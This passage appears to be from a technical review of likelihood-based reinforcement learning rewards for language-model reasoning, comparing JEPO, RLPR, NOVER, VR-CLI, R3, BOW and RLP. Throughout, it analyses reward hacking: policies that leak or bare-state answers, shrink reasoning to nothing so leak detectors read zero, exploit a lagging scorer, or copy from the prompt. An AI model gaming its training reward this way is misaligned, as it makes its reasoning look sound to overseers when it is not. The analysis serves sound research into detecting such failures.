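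Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed the log-probability of y* in two ways, after a single reasoning and from the average probability over 32 reasonings. The gap between the two figures is larger when different reasonings lead to different answers. For Llama on MATH, the per-token gap was 0.11 after log-probability training (−0.79 against −0.68) and 0.65 after probability training (−1.97 against −1.32). This suggests that the log-probability model hedges within each attempt, while the probability model tends to commit to an answer within an attempt and vary between attempts.

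JEPO falls between log-probability and probability, as the calculation predicts. In the runs with four reasonings per question, the difference for Llama on MATH was 0.11 for log-probability, 0.44 for JEPO and 1.04 for probability. JEPO's sampled accuracy was 35.9%, also between the other two, which were 31.8% and 38.0%. Both orderings hold for all four combinations of model and dataset. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampling also explains why log-probability with a single reasoning did poorly on MATH in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, which measured accuracy on sampled answers.

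None of these figures shows whether the reasoning lists several answers or the model just assigns less extreme probabilities after the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report accuracies, likelihoods and lengths, but they don't report inspecting the reasoning text. A simple test would be to count the distinct answers in each piece of reasoning and compare the counts between the probability and log-probability rewards.

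Models can learn to list several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B for three different answers and rewarded each correct one. In one medical example, the trained model's reasoning ranks tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis, with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But this prompt requested several answers, whereas the Meta prompt allowed only one. Lists can also appear without a log-probability reward. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a plain probability reward and sometimes saw reasoning that named only a few candidate words, although their prompt asked for a broad description of what might come next.

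A list of several possible answers reflects the policy's uncertainty more accurately than a confident guess does. When the list is used as reasoning, however, it still leaks the answer, and a log-probability reward encourages it.

### Long answers: the reasoning disappears

On long answers, the plain probability is too small to be a useful reward. Before training, Llama gave the NuminaProof references an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. For a 300-token proof, that is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, so every reasoning in a group gets a reward of practically zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. After training with this reward, the average was still −1.29 and the reasoning was still about 470 tokens long.

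The log-probability reward does give a signal, and the policy responded by dropping its reasoning.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning tokens before | After log-probability | After JEPO | Log-probability per token before | After log-probability | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | 34 | −1.29 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 | 14 | −1.18 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
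| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 15 | −1.35 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 | −1.40 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

The token counts include formatting. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no reasoning, counts as 5 tokens, so the 9 tokens left for Llama on NuminaProof include at most a few words of reasoning. Averaging over 32 reasonings no longer changed the first four decimal places of the likelihood. The policy was in effect writing the proof directly, and its results matched those of supervised fine-tuning.

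A leak detector would report a leak rate of zero for this policy because there is no reasoning left in which to find y*, a paraphrase of it or a hint. Meanwhile, the reward has risen from −1.29 to −1.11 per token. Together, these results would normally suggest that the policy has learned to reason without leaking the answer. Measuring the length of the reasoning, and how much more probable y* is with the reasoning than without it, would expose the problem. Yang and colleagues make the related point in their survey that apparent gains from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter reasoning rather than better reasoning.

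This failure can also occur with an ordinary outcome reward. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning shrank towards zero length after about 70 steps on tasks where guessing the label directly earned as much reward as reasoning first.

### Possible causes

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. Their best-supported idea concerns the start of training. They had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 reasonings for each of 100 questions, then compared length with score. Among reasonings for the same NuminaProof question, longer ones tended to give y* a lower log-probability. The correlation was slightly positive when all questions were pooled, but the update compares reasonings only within a question, so it pushes towards shorter text. On MATH, the within-question correlation with length was negative for the log-probability and slightly positive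 for the probability. On the short-answer datasets, reasoning shortened early in training under the log-probability reward and then recovered, but it did not shorten under the probability reward.

That explains the initial push but not why reasoning recovers for short answers and not for long ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conjecture that long reasoning may take longer to learn because a single score is spread over more tokens, but they note that this doesn't explain why only the logarithm causes the dip. Their other conjecture is that the model can reason internally while it writes a long answer, but not while it writes an answer of a few tokens. Datasets with answers of intermediate length could test this, but they left that to future work.

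The logarithm may also push the model toward empty reasoning. *RLP* (2025), which trains reasoning during pretraining, proves that the average log-probability over sampled reasonings never exceeds the logarithm of their average probability. The two are equal when every reasoning gives the same probability, as happens when the predictor ignores the reasoning. If two reasonings give y* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average log-probability is −1.20, compared with −0.69 if both had given 0.5. Reasoning that sometimes helps and sometimes misleads therefore lowers the reward even when it leaves the average probability unchanged, and empty reasoning avoids that penalty. The link to the collapse is an inference. JEPO's reward reduces the penalty, which would fit the slightly longer reasoning it left on proofs, though it made no difference on Alpaca.

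### Remedies that kept the text but not the benefit

Two of the three ways Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning were a stronger penalty on the KL divergence from the original model and a penalty for each token the reasoning fell short of a minimum length. They tried minimums from 100 to 500 tokens and set the length penalty to roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less probable than they were without the penalty. Any text satisfies the length penalty, so the longer reasoning needn't contain an argument.

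The third remedy addressed the possibility that the model wasn't used to writing a proof after its own reasoning. They had the original model generate reasoning, attached the reference proofs, and trained the model to predict only the proofs, given the reasoning. Reinforcement learning from this "warm start" left Llama with about 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning. The likelihoods still only matched those from supervised fine-tuning, so the remaining reasoning brought no measurable benefit.

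Pressure towards shorter reasoning isn't always harmful, though its timing seems to matter. Kao and colleagues penalised long reasoning on short-answer questions whenever a group's scores were nearly identical, and also filtered the training questions. Average accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.0%. When they applied the penalty from the first step instead of phasing it in later, accuracy on three benchmarks was 5 to 9 points lower.

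### JEPO's longer training

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports a better result for JEPO on proofs from the same source. With 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, JEPO made unseen proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes over the data, and levelled off at a better value. In the Meta comparison, JEPO on NuminaProof about matched supervised fine-tuning for Llama (−1.110 against −1.113) and was slightly behind it for Qwen.

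Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training, since the JEPO work trained for about ten times as long. But the 8-billion-parameter JEPO runs also used 128 questions per update and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 8 questions and 10⁻⁵ in the Meta comparison. Those JEPO runs included a small KL penalty and a large penalty for responses in the wrong format. The JEPO work also used larger models, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered.

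It is also unclear how much reasoning remained in the JEPO runs. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* says that reasoning for proofs tends to be an outline, which suggests that some remained, but the paper gives no lengths and doesn't measure how probable the proofs would be without the reasoning. Its evaluation on proofs, like Meta's, uses only likelihoods, so neither study shows whether the trained models prove more theorems.

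## RLPR, NOVER and VR-CLI, which score reasoning against a baseline

A reference answer can be probable even when the reasoning contributes nothing. The question may make it easy to guess, or the scorer may infer it without the reasoning, as in the long-answer runs where the policy stopped reasoning. To correct for this, two methods from 2025, RLPR and VR-CLI, score the answer again without the reasoning and reward only the improvement. A third, NOVER, ranks each piece of reasoning against the others in its group. In all three, the policy never sees y*, so it can't copy it, although VR-CLI's prompt does contain a summary of the text that the scorer has to predict.

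### RLPR: an average, minus a baseline

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy as the scorer, as VeriFree does, but average the probabilities of the reference tokens instead of multiplying them. The reward has three steps:

- r = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token of y* given x, z and the earlier tokens of y*
- r′ = the same average with z left out
- R = r − r′, with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1

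RLPR averages the token probabilities because one unlikely token can dominate a product. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Training with the likelihood of the whole sequence instead lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

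The average also rewards partly right answers. Suppose the scorer splits "15:25" into the tokens "15", ":" and "25", and the reasoning ends with the wrong time, "15:35". The probabilities might be 0.98, 0.99 and 0.01. Their product is about 0.01 but their average is 0.66, so a wrong time in the right hour receives two thirds of the maximum reward before the baseline is subtracted. The reward therefore no longer equals expected accuracy. Yu, Ji and colleagues regard partial credit as a strength, and argue that "199" is generally a better answer than "1" when the reference is "200". But partial credit also means that a leaked hint can receive most of the reward by fixing only the hour, which a blind policy can guess more easily than the minute.

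To check the reward, Yu, Ji and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or incorrect, then measured how reliably each scoring method ranked correct responses above incorrect ones. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability reward beat both, even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters computed it. But a bare correct answer and a full derivation both count as correct in this test, so it can't detect leakage, and the paper's main text has no other test for leaked answers.

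### Why the baseline cancels

For any one question, r′ is a single number b that doesn't depend on the reasoning. Subtracting it from every reward in a group lowers the group's average by the same amount, so every advantage stays as it was:

(Rᵢ − b) − average(R − b) = Rᵢ − average(R)

*NOVER* (2025) proves the same for a percentage improvement, which also divides every score by the baseline. GRPO cancels that factor too when it divides by the group's standard deviation. So if reasoning that leaks the answer and reasoning that derives it both score 0.95, no baseline of this kind can separate them.

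Clipping stops the cancellation, but it also affects other reasonings. The example below uses invented scores for the train question and a baseline of 0.50. Each advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward.

| Reasoning | Score | Score minus baseline | After clipping | Advantage without clipping | Advantage with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 15:25 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
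| Only states 15:25 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Makes vague remarks | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| States a wrong time | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.23 |

The clip sets the reward to zero for any reasoning that does worse than no reasoning. If a whole group falls below the baseline, the policy learns nothing from the question, whereas without the clip the least harmful reasoning would gain probability. The clip is a sensible safeguard against that, but it has no effect on a leaked answer, which scores far above the baseline.

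In RLPR's ablation, accuracy without the baseline step was 2.7 points lower on TheoremQA and 2.4 points lower on Minerva. If the update compares rewards within each group, the subtraction can't have caused this difference by itself. The clip is the more likely cause, perhaps together with a filter that drops questions whose rewards vary too little, since a group clipped to all zeros has no variation. The effect is also modest, since 2.7 points on the 747 TheoremQA questions used is about 20 questions.

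Even when a baseline cancels in training, it is still useful as a measurement. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reporting how much the reasoning adds to the probability of y* would have exposed the empty reasoning.

### NOVER: only the order counts

Because the baseline cancels, *NOVER* leaves it out. Its scorer is a lagging copy of the policy, which moves a tenth of the way towards the current policy every 100 steps. The score is a perplexity, so lower is better:

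P = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens of y*) / (n × N))

Here n is the number of tokens in y*, and N is 1 plus the logarithm of the number of tokens in z. The paper introduces N to reduce a length bias, but the formula as printed favours longer reasoning. If the reference tokens have an average log-probability of −1, then 50 tokens of reasoning give a score of 1.23 and 500 tokens give a better score of 1.15, although y* is equally probable in both cases.

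Training then uses only the order of these scores. For open-ended tasks, the reasonings in a group of eight earn 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8, from best to worst. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, the best reasoning earns 1 and the rest earn 0. An efficiency reward adds the share of the other reasonings in the group that are both longer and worse than the one being scored. A response earns either reward only if it puts its reasoning and answer between the required tags.

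Ranking can turn a trivial difference in wording into the whole reward. If the bare "15:25" scores 1.10 and the derivation 1.11, the winner-takes-all version, in which the lower score wins, gives them rewards of 1 and 0. The efficiency reward widens the gap because the bare statement is also shorter. If the scores were reversed, the derivation would win, and the bare statement would get no efficiency reward, because being shorter is not enough on its own.

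*NOVER* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the policy's reasoning into six types at successive stages of training. The share of "direct" reasoning, which recalls facts or conclusions without further analysis, rose notably. The paper attributes this to the efficiency reward and interprets it as the removal of redundant steps. Some of this reasoning could equally be answers given without working, since the classification doesn't record whether the recalled item was the final answer.

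Another of the six types, "enumeration", covers reasoning that lists possibilities without immediately choosing one, so its frequency roughly measures how often the reasoning lists candidate answers. It would also include ordinary deliberation that lists several options and settles on one later. *NOVER* reports that the types other than direct reasoning appeared during training and gradually stabilised, so there is no sign that listing became dominant.

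Judged on its own generated answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3% on seven datasets, against 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.6% for the untrained model with a prompt to reason. *NOVER* has no test for leaked answers, but one of its weaker results, on FANToM, is mildly reassuring. FANToM contains questions about what people in a conversation believe. Some have no answer because the person was absent at the time, and the reference for these is that the person is unaware. The model learned this pattern through supervised fine-tuning and reached 29.7%, while NOVER reached 23.4%. NOVER's policy rarely produced such answers by itself, so the reward had little to reinforce. This would be expected if the reward conveys little of the reference's wording to a policy that cannot see it.

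### Explosion and collapse

*NOVER* describes two ways training failed when parts of the method were missing. In "reasoning explosion" the policy wrote overlong, garbled text that broke the required format. In "reasoning collapse" it wrote almost nothing, for example a single keyword naming the academic discipline of the problem.

| Parts in use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Format and ranking rewards | explosion or collapse |
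| The same, plus regular updates to the scorer | much more stable, with an occasional late explosion |
| Efficiency reward, and no reward at all for badly formatted responses | repeated failures, each with a partial recovery |
| Everything | stable for over 200,000 steps |

Neither failure is leakage in the sense used here. The word "physics" doesn't state the arrival time or narrow it down, and the subject is already clear from the question, which is part of the scorer's input. Such a keyword can earn a reward because some reasoning is always ranked first, even in a group where none of it helps. A search for y* would find nothing in the keyword or in the empty reasoning on long answers.

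The garbled text is harder to classify because *NOVER* doesn't report whether it contained answers. The length factor N may have encouraged the garbling, although the paper doesn't suggest this. *NOVER* instead attributes it to a scorer that is out of sync with the policy. The ablation supports this, since updating the scorer helped a great deal. It also suggests that the policy was exploiting fixed quirks of an old scorer, and makes it less likely that the policy and scorer had developed a shared way of encoding information.

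*NOVER* argues that using a copy of the policy as scorer doesn't mean the model is judging its own work, because the reference answer anchors the score. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. The ablation fits both views. The reference was the same in every run, but training still failed when the scorer lagged too far behind the policy.

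The keyword leaves the probability of y* roughly unchanged, so requiring a minimum improvement over the baseline, as VR-CLI does, would have kept it from earning a reward.

### VR-CLI: predicting the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, train a policy to plan the next chapter of a novel. The policy reads information about the book, reasons about it and ends with a detailed plan. The scorer, a frozen copy of the untrained policy, reads the same information and the plan, but not the reasoning that came before the plan. The reference y* is the true next chapter, and the improvement is the percentage by which the plan lowers its perplexity:

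I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 if perplexity improves by less than 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 from 2% up. These thresholds look tiny because perplexity is an average per token. Over a training chapter of average length, 2,453 tokens, a 0.05% fall in perplexity makes the whole chapter about 3.4 times as probable, and a 1% fall makes it about 50 billion times as probable. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans raised the chapter's perplexity by 0.06% on average.

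The threshold works like RLPR's clip. If no plan in a group reaches 0.05%, they all earn zero, so the policy isn't trained to prefer the best of them.

The prompt is unusually informative because it contains a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on three main characters, the full previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one. The synopses come from a study-guide website and average 154 tokens, about 7.4% of the chapter's length. They give the policy a rough account of what happens in y*, but not the author's wording. One synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." Without a baseline, a plan that repeats this sentence would be rewarded for leaking part of the chapter in paraphrase. With the baseline, the scorer has the synopsis in its context for both calculations, so repeating it should add little to the reward.

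### Copying from the prompt still increased

Gurung and Lapata report the share of three-word sequences in the reasoning that did not appear in the prompt. Training lowered this share from 60.7% to 29.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 62.2% to 48.8% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Copying from the prompt thus became much more common, even though the reward should give little credit for it.

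Some of this repetition is harmless, since the policy was meant to cite the story information before reasoning about it. But repetition can also raise the score. The prompt runs to about 6,400 tokens, and the scorer probably finds a fact harder to use in the middle of it than just before the chapter. Repeating a sentence also kept raising its probability in the *Learning to Break the Loop* experiments. A plan that restates the relevant facts next to y* might therefore clear a 0.05% threshold without adding any new ideas. Choosing those facts is part of planning, so calling all of this leakage would be too harsh. The baseline only subtracts what the scorer would have used without the plan, so the plan still gets credit for helping the scorer use more of its prompt.

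The baseline also doesn't protect against an answer the policy has memorized. Suppose the book was in the policy's pretraining data and the policy reproduced one 20-token sentence of the chapter in its plan. If that sentence gained 2.02 per token, as much as the repeated sentences in Liu and Chu's factual tests, the perplexity of an average chapter would fall by about 1.6%, which is enough for a reward of 0.9.

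To limit this risk, Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, with 22 for training and four each for validation and testing. Llama 3.3, which wrote the summaries and character notes for the prompts, has training data ending in December 2023, before any of the books came out. But the policy and scorer were Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, so they could have been trained on some of the books. Gurung and Lapata report only that they found little evidence of contamination in these models. Because the data is split by book, memorised training chapters can't explain results on the test books.

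For the human evaluation, a copy of the untrained model wrote chapters from the plans, and people employed in creative writing compared the chapters in pairs. The estimated probability that they preferred a chapter from a trained plan was 76.5% against a chapter written without a plan and 64.7% against one from an untrained plan. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements, so the second figure is weak evidence. Across 60 judgements, the perplexity improvement correlated with human preference at 0.33. Readers saw the finished chapters, and the paper's main text doesn't test whether plans leak text from the reference.

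### A comparison that changes with the plan

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that plans from the plain version of VR-CLI instead became repetitive and filled with generic writing advice. One plan repeatedly states what "the chapter ends with" and adds that the chapter is important to the story. Its reasoning also contains the unfilled placeholder "Source A says X".

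Their remedy is a contrastive term:

R = I(true next chapter) − 0.5 × I(random chapter from another book)

Every plan in a group is scored on the same random chapter, but the term doesn't cancel, because plans can differ in how much they help with that chapter. For example, a generic plan that improves the true chapter by 1.0% and the random one by 0.9% would score 0.55, while a specific plan with improvements of 1.0% and 0.1% would score 0.95. The plain reward would give both plans the same score.

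The ratio of distinct words to all words roughly tripled in the plans, from 0.046 to 0.136, and rose from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. In the example Gurung and colleagues print, the new plan names the people in the scene and the accusation that an officer will reveal. The reasoning for that plan takes the accusation directly from the synopsis, so the plan is more specific partly because it stays closer to the prompt.

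A contrastive term can't discourage real leaks, because a chapter's own sentences are the text most specific to it. The remembered sentence from the earlier example would improve prediction of the true chapter by 1.6% and of a random one by about zero, so it would keep its full score. Gurung and colleagues measure diversity, chapter quality and the contrastive score, none of which would reveal copied text.

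*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, uses a different baseline. It measures how much the policy's first few steps raise the probability of the rest of a model solution, then subtracts the same measurement with those steps masked. The masked text can differ between reasonings, so this baseline may not cancel either. The method was designed because rewarding only the final answer's probability can lead to "shortcut" solutions with flawed logic. But masking removes a stated answer along with any derivation, so the difference rewards both. The policy also writes the model solutions with y* in its prompt, so the method has the problems of answer-conditioned reasoning too.

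### Style and opening words in long references

Nearly every token in a short reference such as "15:25" carries part of the answer, but a paragraph or chapter also contains function words, stock phrases and the author's stylistic habits. Reasoning that makes these easier to predict raises the reward without revealing any of the answer's content. The generic writing advice may have worked this way, since advice that helps with any chapter can't be supplying the plot of a particular one.

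Such credit is likely to arise at the opening words of y*, where the scorer's predictions are conditioned only on the question and the reasoning. Later predictions are also conditioned on the earlier tokens of y*, which already show its style.

An example in *NOVER* shows how hard it is to separate wording from content. The question is how the body eliminates excess cholesterol, with a request to explain "the gastrohepatic cycle". The reference answer begins by naming that cycle as the primary mechanism. One reasoning trace opens with nearly the same sentence and has a perplexity of 1.41. The other opens with the same first words but names the excretion of bile acids instead, and has a perplexity of 1.52.

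*NOVER* presents the first as clearly better science. But the first wrongly places the conversion of cholesterol into bile acids in the small intestine, whereas the second correctly places it in the liver. The second wrongly claims that fibre reduces cholesterol excretion. The first may have scored better because of its physiology or because it shared a phrase with the reference, and the perplexities can't distinguish between these explanations. The phrase was in the question, so the policy could have used it without seeing y*.

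In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to separate the reference tokens that depend on the reasoning from the rest. One of their tasks is to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers. In their example, one reasoning trace correctly noted that a section had moved, and another gave up. The summed log-probability of the reference tokens was higher for the trace that gave up, largely because the better trace made a single token, "2", less likely. They estimate that typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens in a reference depend noticeably on the reasoning, and these tokens have less influence on an average as the reference gets longer.

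Their reward, R3, gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies more between the reasonings in a group:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × clip(pᵢⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(ωσⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ωσₖ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of reference token j after reasoning i, σⱼ measures how much the model's certainty about that token varies across the group, and ω sets how sharply the weights favour variable tokens. The clip keeps each probability between roughly 0.05 and 0.85. Tokens that stay below this range usually reflect a mismatch in style, and those that stay above it are predictable anyway.

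In effect, the weights do for each token what a baseline is meant to do for the whole answer, and they don't cancel out. If every reasoning in the group repeats the same fact from the prompt, the answer tokens it predicts have nearly the same likelihood each time, so they receive little weight. Stylistic tokens that are equally likely throughout the group also receive little weight, but a style that only some of the reasonings adopt can still earn credit.

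The same weighting magnifies the effect of a leak. For example, suppose 98 tokens of a 100-token reference have a probability of 0.6 whatever the reasoning. The other two tokens give the answer, and have a probability of 0.8 after the half of the group that states it and 0.1 after the rest. The plain average differs by 0.014 between the two halves, while R3 differs by about 0.28 if ω is 10, a value invented for this example. R3 gives the answer tokens the same extra weight whether the reasoning derived the answer or merely stated it.

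The upper limit on probabilities reduces one advantage of stating the answer without deriving it. If a derivation brings a token to 0.90 and a bare "15:25" brings it to 0.98, both count as about 0.85. Small differences in wording near the top of the scale, which can decide the ranking in NOVER, therefore no longer do so. A filter also skips questions on which the reasonings score almost the same, so that dividing by a small standard deviation can't inflate the remaining differences.

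Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also found groups in which no response revised the paragraph, yet some responses still received positive advantages, and training eventually collapsed. They therefore have the model write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and check that the reference meets them. During training, they reject a group of responses unless enough of its final answers satisfy each criterion and its highest-scoring responses satisfy most of them. These checks would stop a policy from earning rewards with empty answers, but they apply only to the final answer. Neither they nor the variance filter detects the reference in the reasoning, so a response that states the right revision without arguing for it can pass every check.

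## BOW, where the scorer reads only the reasoning

In RLPR and VR-CLI, the scorer reads the question as well as the policy's text, so a plan can score well by repeating facts the scorer already had. BOW ("bottlenecked next word exploration"), which Shen and colleagues first posted in June 2025 and later revised, withholds the question from the scorer. The policy reads a passage x from a story and reasons about the next word without seeing it. A frozen scorer then reads only that reasoning, z, and the reward is the probability p(y*|z) that it gives the actual next word, y*.

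The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The same Llama model, without BOW training, was the scorer for both. The training text was 178 short mystery stories. GPT-4.1 mini selected about 45,000 positions where the next word seemed to need reasoning, which excluded cases like the "of" after "a pair".

### Two methods that keep the passage in view

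Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a 14-billion-parameter model reason about the next token of a mathematical text and then make one prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the true continuation and stops at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They argue that such a rule "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking". Wrong predictions do earn nothing, but the rule ignores the reasoning, and many of the predictions didn't need any. On the easiest of three test sets, the model before this training got 41.6% of tokens right by predicting them directly, and the trained model got 45.1% right with reasoning. On the hardest, the figures were 20.4% and 23.8%.

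*RLP* uses a likelihood reward for the same task. The policy writes a thought before one token of ordinary text, then scores that token itself:

R = log p(y*|x,z) − log p̄(y*|x)

Here p̄ is a slowly moving average of the policy's past versions, which is given the text without the thought. *RLP* describes the lag in this baseline as a protection against reward hacking. But the baseline cancels within each group of thoughts, as RLPR's does, so the thoughts are compared only on log p(y*|x,z), which is computed with the passage in view. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%.

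### The bypass theorem

In the revised paper, Shen and colleagues give a short proof that a reward can fail to constrain the reasoning if the scorer also reads the passage.

1. The policy writes z using only x, so z holds no information about y* that isn't already in x.
2. An ideal scorer therefore gives y* the same probability with or without the reasoning: p(y*|x,z) = p(y*|x).
3. Every reasoning about that passage earns the same reward.
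4. The expected update to the reasoning is then zero, because Σ p(z|x) · ∇log p(z|x) = ∇Σ p(z|x) = ∇1 = 0, where the sums run over all possible reasonings.

A companion theorem covers rewards that depend only on the final answer, as in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. If the policy learns to predict the word from the passage regardless of the reasoning it has written, its predictions can keep improving while the reasoning gets no useful signal. The reasoning could then contain anything, such as the phrase "reasoning process here" that a Llama model wrote on futoshiki puzzles.

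The argument depends largely on the scorer being ideal. An ideal scorer would give the correct arrival time, 15:25, a probability of 1 from the question alone. A real one might give it 0.4 without the written steps and 0.98 with them, because the steps do part of its computation. VeriFree and RLPR depend on this difference. *RLP* apparently does too, since its average score was 11.5% when training capped thoughts at 64 tokens, well below the untrained model, and 42.2% with a cap of 2,048. Such a large effect would be surprising if the thoughts didn't affect the reward.

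So the theorem describes a limiting case, which a method approaches as its questions become easier for the scorer to answer without the reasoning. It shows that a scorer with the passage can ignore the reasoning, but not that any particular scorer does. The closest observed case is the long-answer runs, in which the policy stopped reasoning and did no worse.

### What hiding the passage achieves

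Once the passage is hidden, the scorer can use only what is in z, but the policy can weaken this restriction by copying the passage into z. Under BOW's prompt, the policy is supposed to write reasoning that makes sense without the passage, and most of the printed examples open by quoting it. If the reasoning quotes "I rolled up the", the scorer can predict "window" from the quotation and ignore everything after it. The printed passages are single sentences, however, and with a story of up to 2,048 tokens the policy has more need to select the relevant clues. Shen and colleagues accept that the reasoning may restate the passage, and claim only that the scorer's evidence must come from the reasoning.

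*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) hides the question in the same way on tasks with definite answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 19.6% to 57.1% although the model had to answer from its reasoning alone. Average accuracy across tasks was about 3 to 4 points lower than in a version that could also see the question. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the answer's log-probability more than in that version, so the answer depended more on z.

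That is a useful gain for a modest loss of accuracy, but the prediction can depend on z even when z contains no derivation of the answer. If the reasoning is only "15:25", changing it to "15:52" also ruins the prediction.

### Naming the word

Hiding the passage from the scorer also gives the policy more incentive to name a likely word, because a vague hint is less useful without the passage. The policy still has no access to the reference answer, so it can only name its own guess, but naming it is a direct way to earn reward whenever the guess is right.

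*Thinking as Compression* (2026) deals with a similar incentive. Its policy condenses a long document into a short trace, and a frozen model answers from the question and the trace without the document. The reward depends on whether the generated answer matches the reference, and a rule gives zero to traces it flags for patterns such as "direct answer disclosure". Even so, one of the printed traces contains the answer to the question, that Gina launched an ad campaign on 29 January 2023. In this case, extracting the right evidence from the document means disclosing the answer.

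In BOW, Shen and colleagues saw reasoning narrow to a few specific words. They print three examples from a policy trained with the plain reward:

- For "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the", the reasoning lists a window, car window, shade, curtain and blanket, and recommends "window" three times.
- For a hospital passage that ends "initiate broad-spectrum", it mentions "therapy" and "treatment" but settles on "antibiotic".
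- For an accounting rule about when "control" passes to a customer, it ends with the line "Output: transfers".

All three cite clues from the passage, so they do more than state an answer. But the scorer could use the favoured word and ignore the rest. The paper does not report how often this happened, and training may not have caused all of it, since the untrained model also reduced the thunderstorm passage to "window" or "curtains".

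### How the scorer's settings affect lists

Shen and colleagues computed the reward from the scorer's probabilities at temperature 5, which means taking the fifth root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They also gave zero reward unless the first token of y* was among the scorer's 100 most probable tokens.

One of their examples shows why the temperature matters. In the passage, a dehydrated runner grabs "a bottle of", and the reasoning lists water, sports drink, juice and electrolyte solution. The Llama scorer gave "water" a probability of 0.7575 and "juice" 0.0024, a ratio of about 316 to 1. At temperature 5 the ratio falls to about 3 to 1, so "juice" would earn a fair reward for a mention near the end of the list. The researchers rejected the Qwen model as a scorer because it gave "water" 0.9995 and the other words almost no probability.

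A plain probability reward favours committing to the best guess, as the earlier comparison of three arrival times showed. A high temperature can reverse this. If it applies to the scorer's whole vocabulary, most of the rescaling comes from tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and the reward is roughly proportional to the fifth root of the original probability. With the same beliefs about the train (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), committing to "15:25" then earns 0.70 on average, while listing all three times evenly earns 0.80, in the same arbitrary units. This is an inference from the reported settings, and Shen and colleagues don't discuss it, but it could help explain why so many lists remained under a probability reward.

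### The breadth regulariser

To discourage narrow reasoning, Shen and colleagues subtract a penalty:

R = p(y*|z) − α · Σ |p(w|z) − p(w|x)|, with α = 0.1

For this second term, the scorer reads only the passage. The sum runs over the 100 tokens w with the highest probability in that reading, and measures how far their probabilities shift when the scorer reads the reasoning instead.

Suppose a passage ends "The nurse wasn't sure about the dose, so she asked the", and the next word is "doctor". The probabilities below are invented and don't include the effect of temperature.

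| Word | After the passage | After reasoning that names only "doctor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| surgeon | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The differences add up to 0.76, so the penalty for naming "doctor" is 0.076, which reduces the reward to about 0.90. A broader description, such as "someone who can confirm a prescription", might reproduce the first column exactly, in which case it would have no penalty but a reward of only 0.60. If "doctor" is right 60% of the time, naming it still gives a higher average reward, 0.52 against 0.46. In this example, the description would be the better choice only if α exceeded about 0.17.

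The actual penalty is probably stronger than these numbers show. At temperature 5, a word with an original probability of 0.001 gets about a quarter of the weight of a word with 0.98. If the penalty uses the same temperature, small shifts in the probabilities of a hundred words can outweigh the gain on the true word.

The penalty also applies to sound reasoning. If a derivation raises the probability of "15:25" from 0.4 to 0.98, the differences add up to 1.16 and the penalty is 0.116, the same as for a bare statement with the same effect. The penalty is largest when reasoning corrects a wrong initial prediction by the scorer, which is also when reasoning is most useful.

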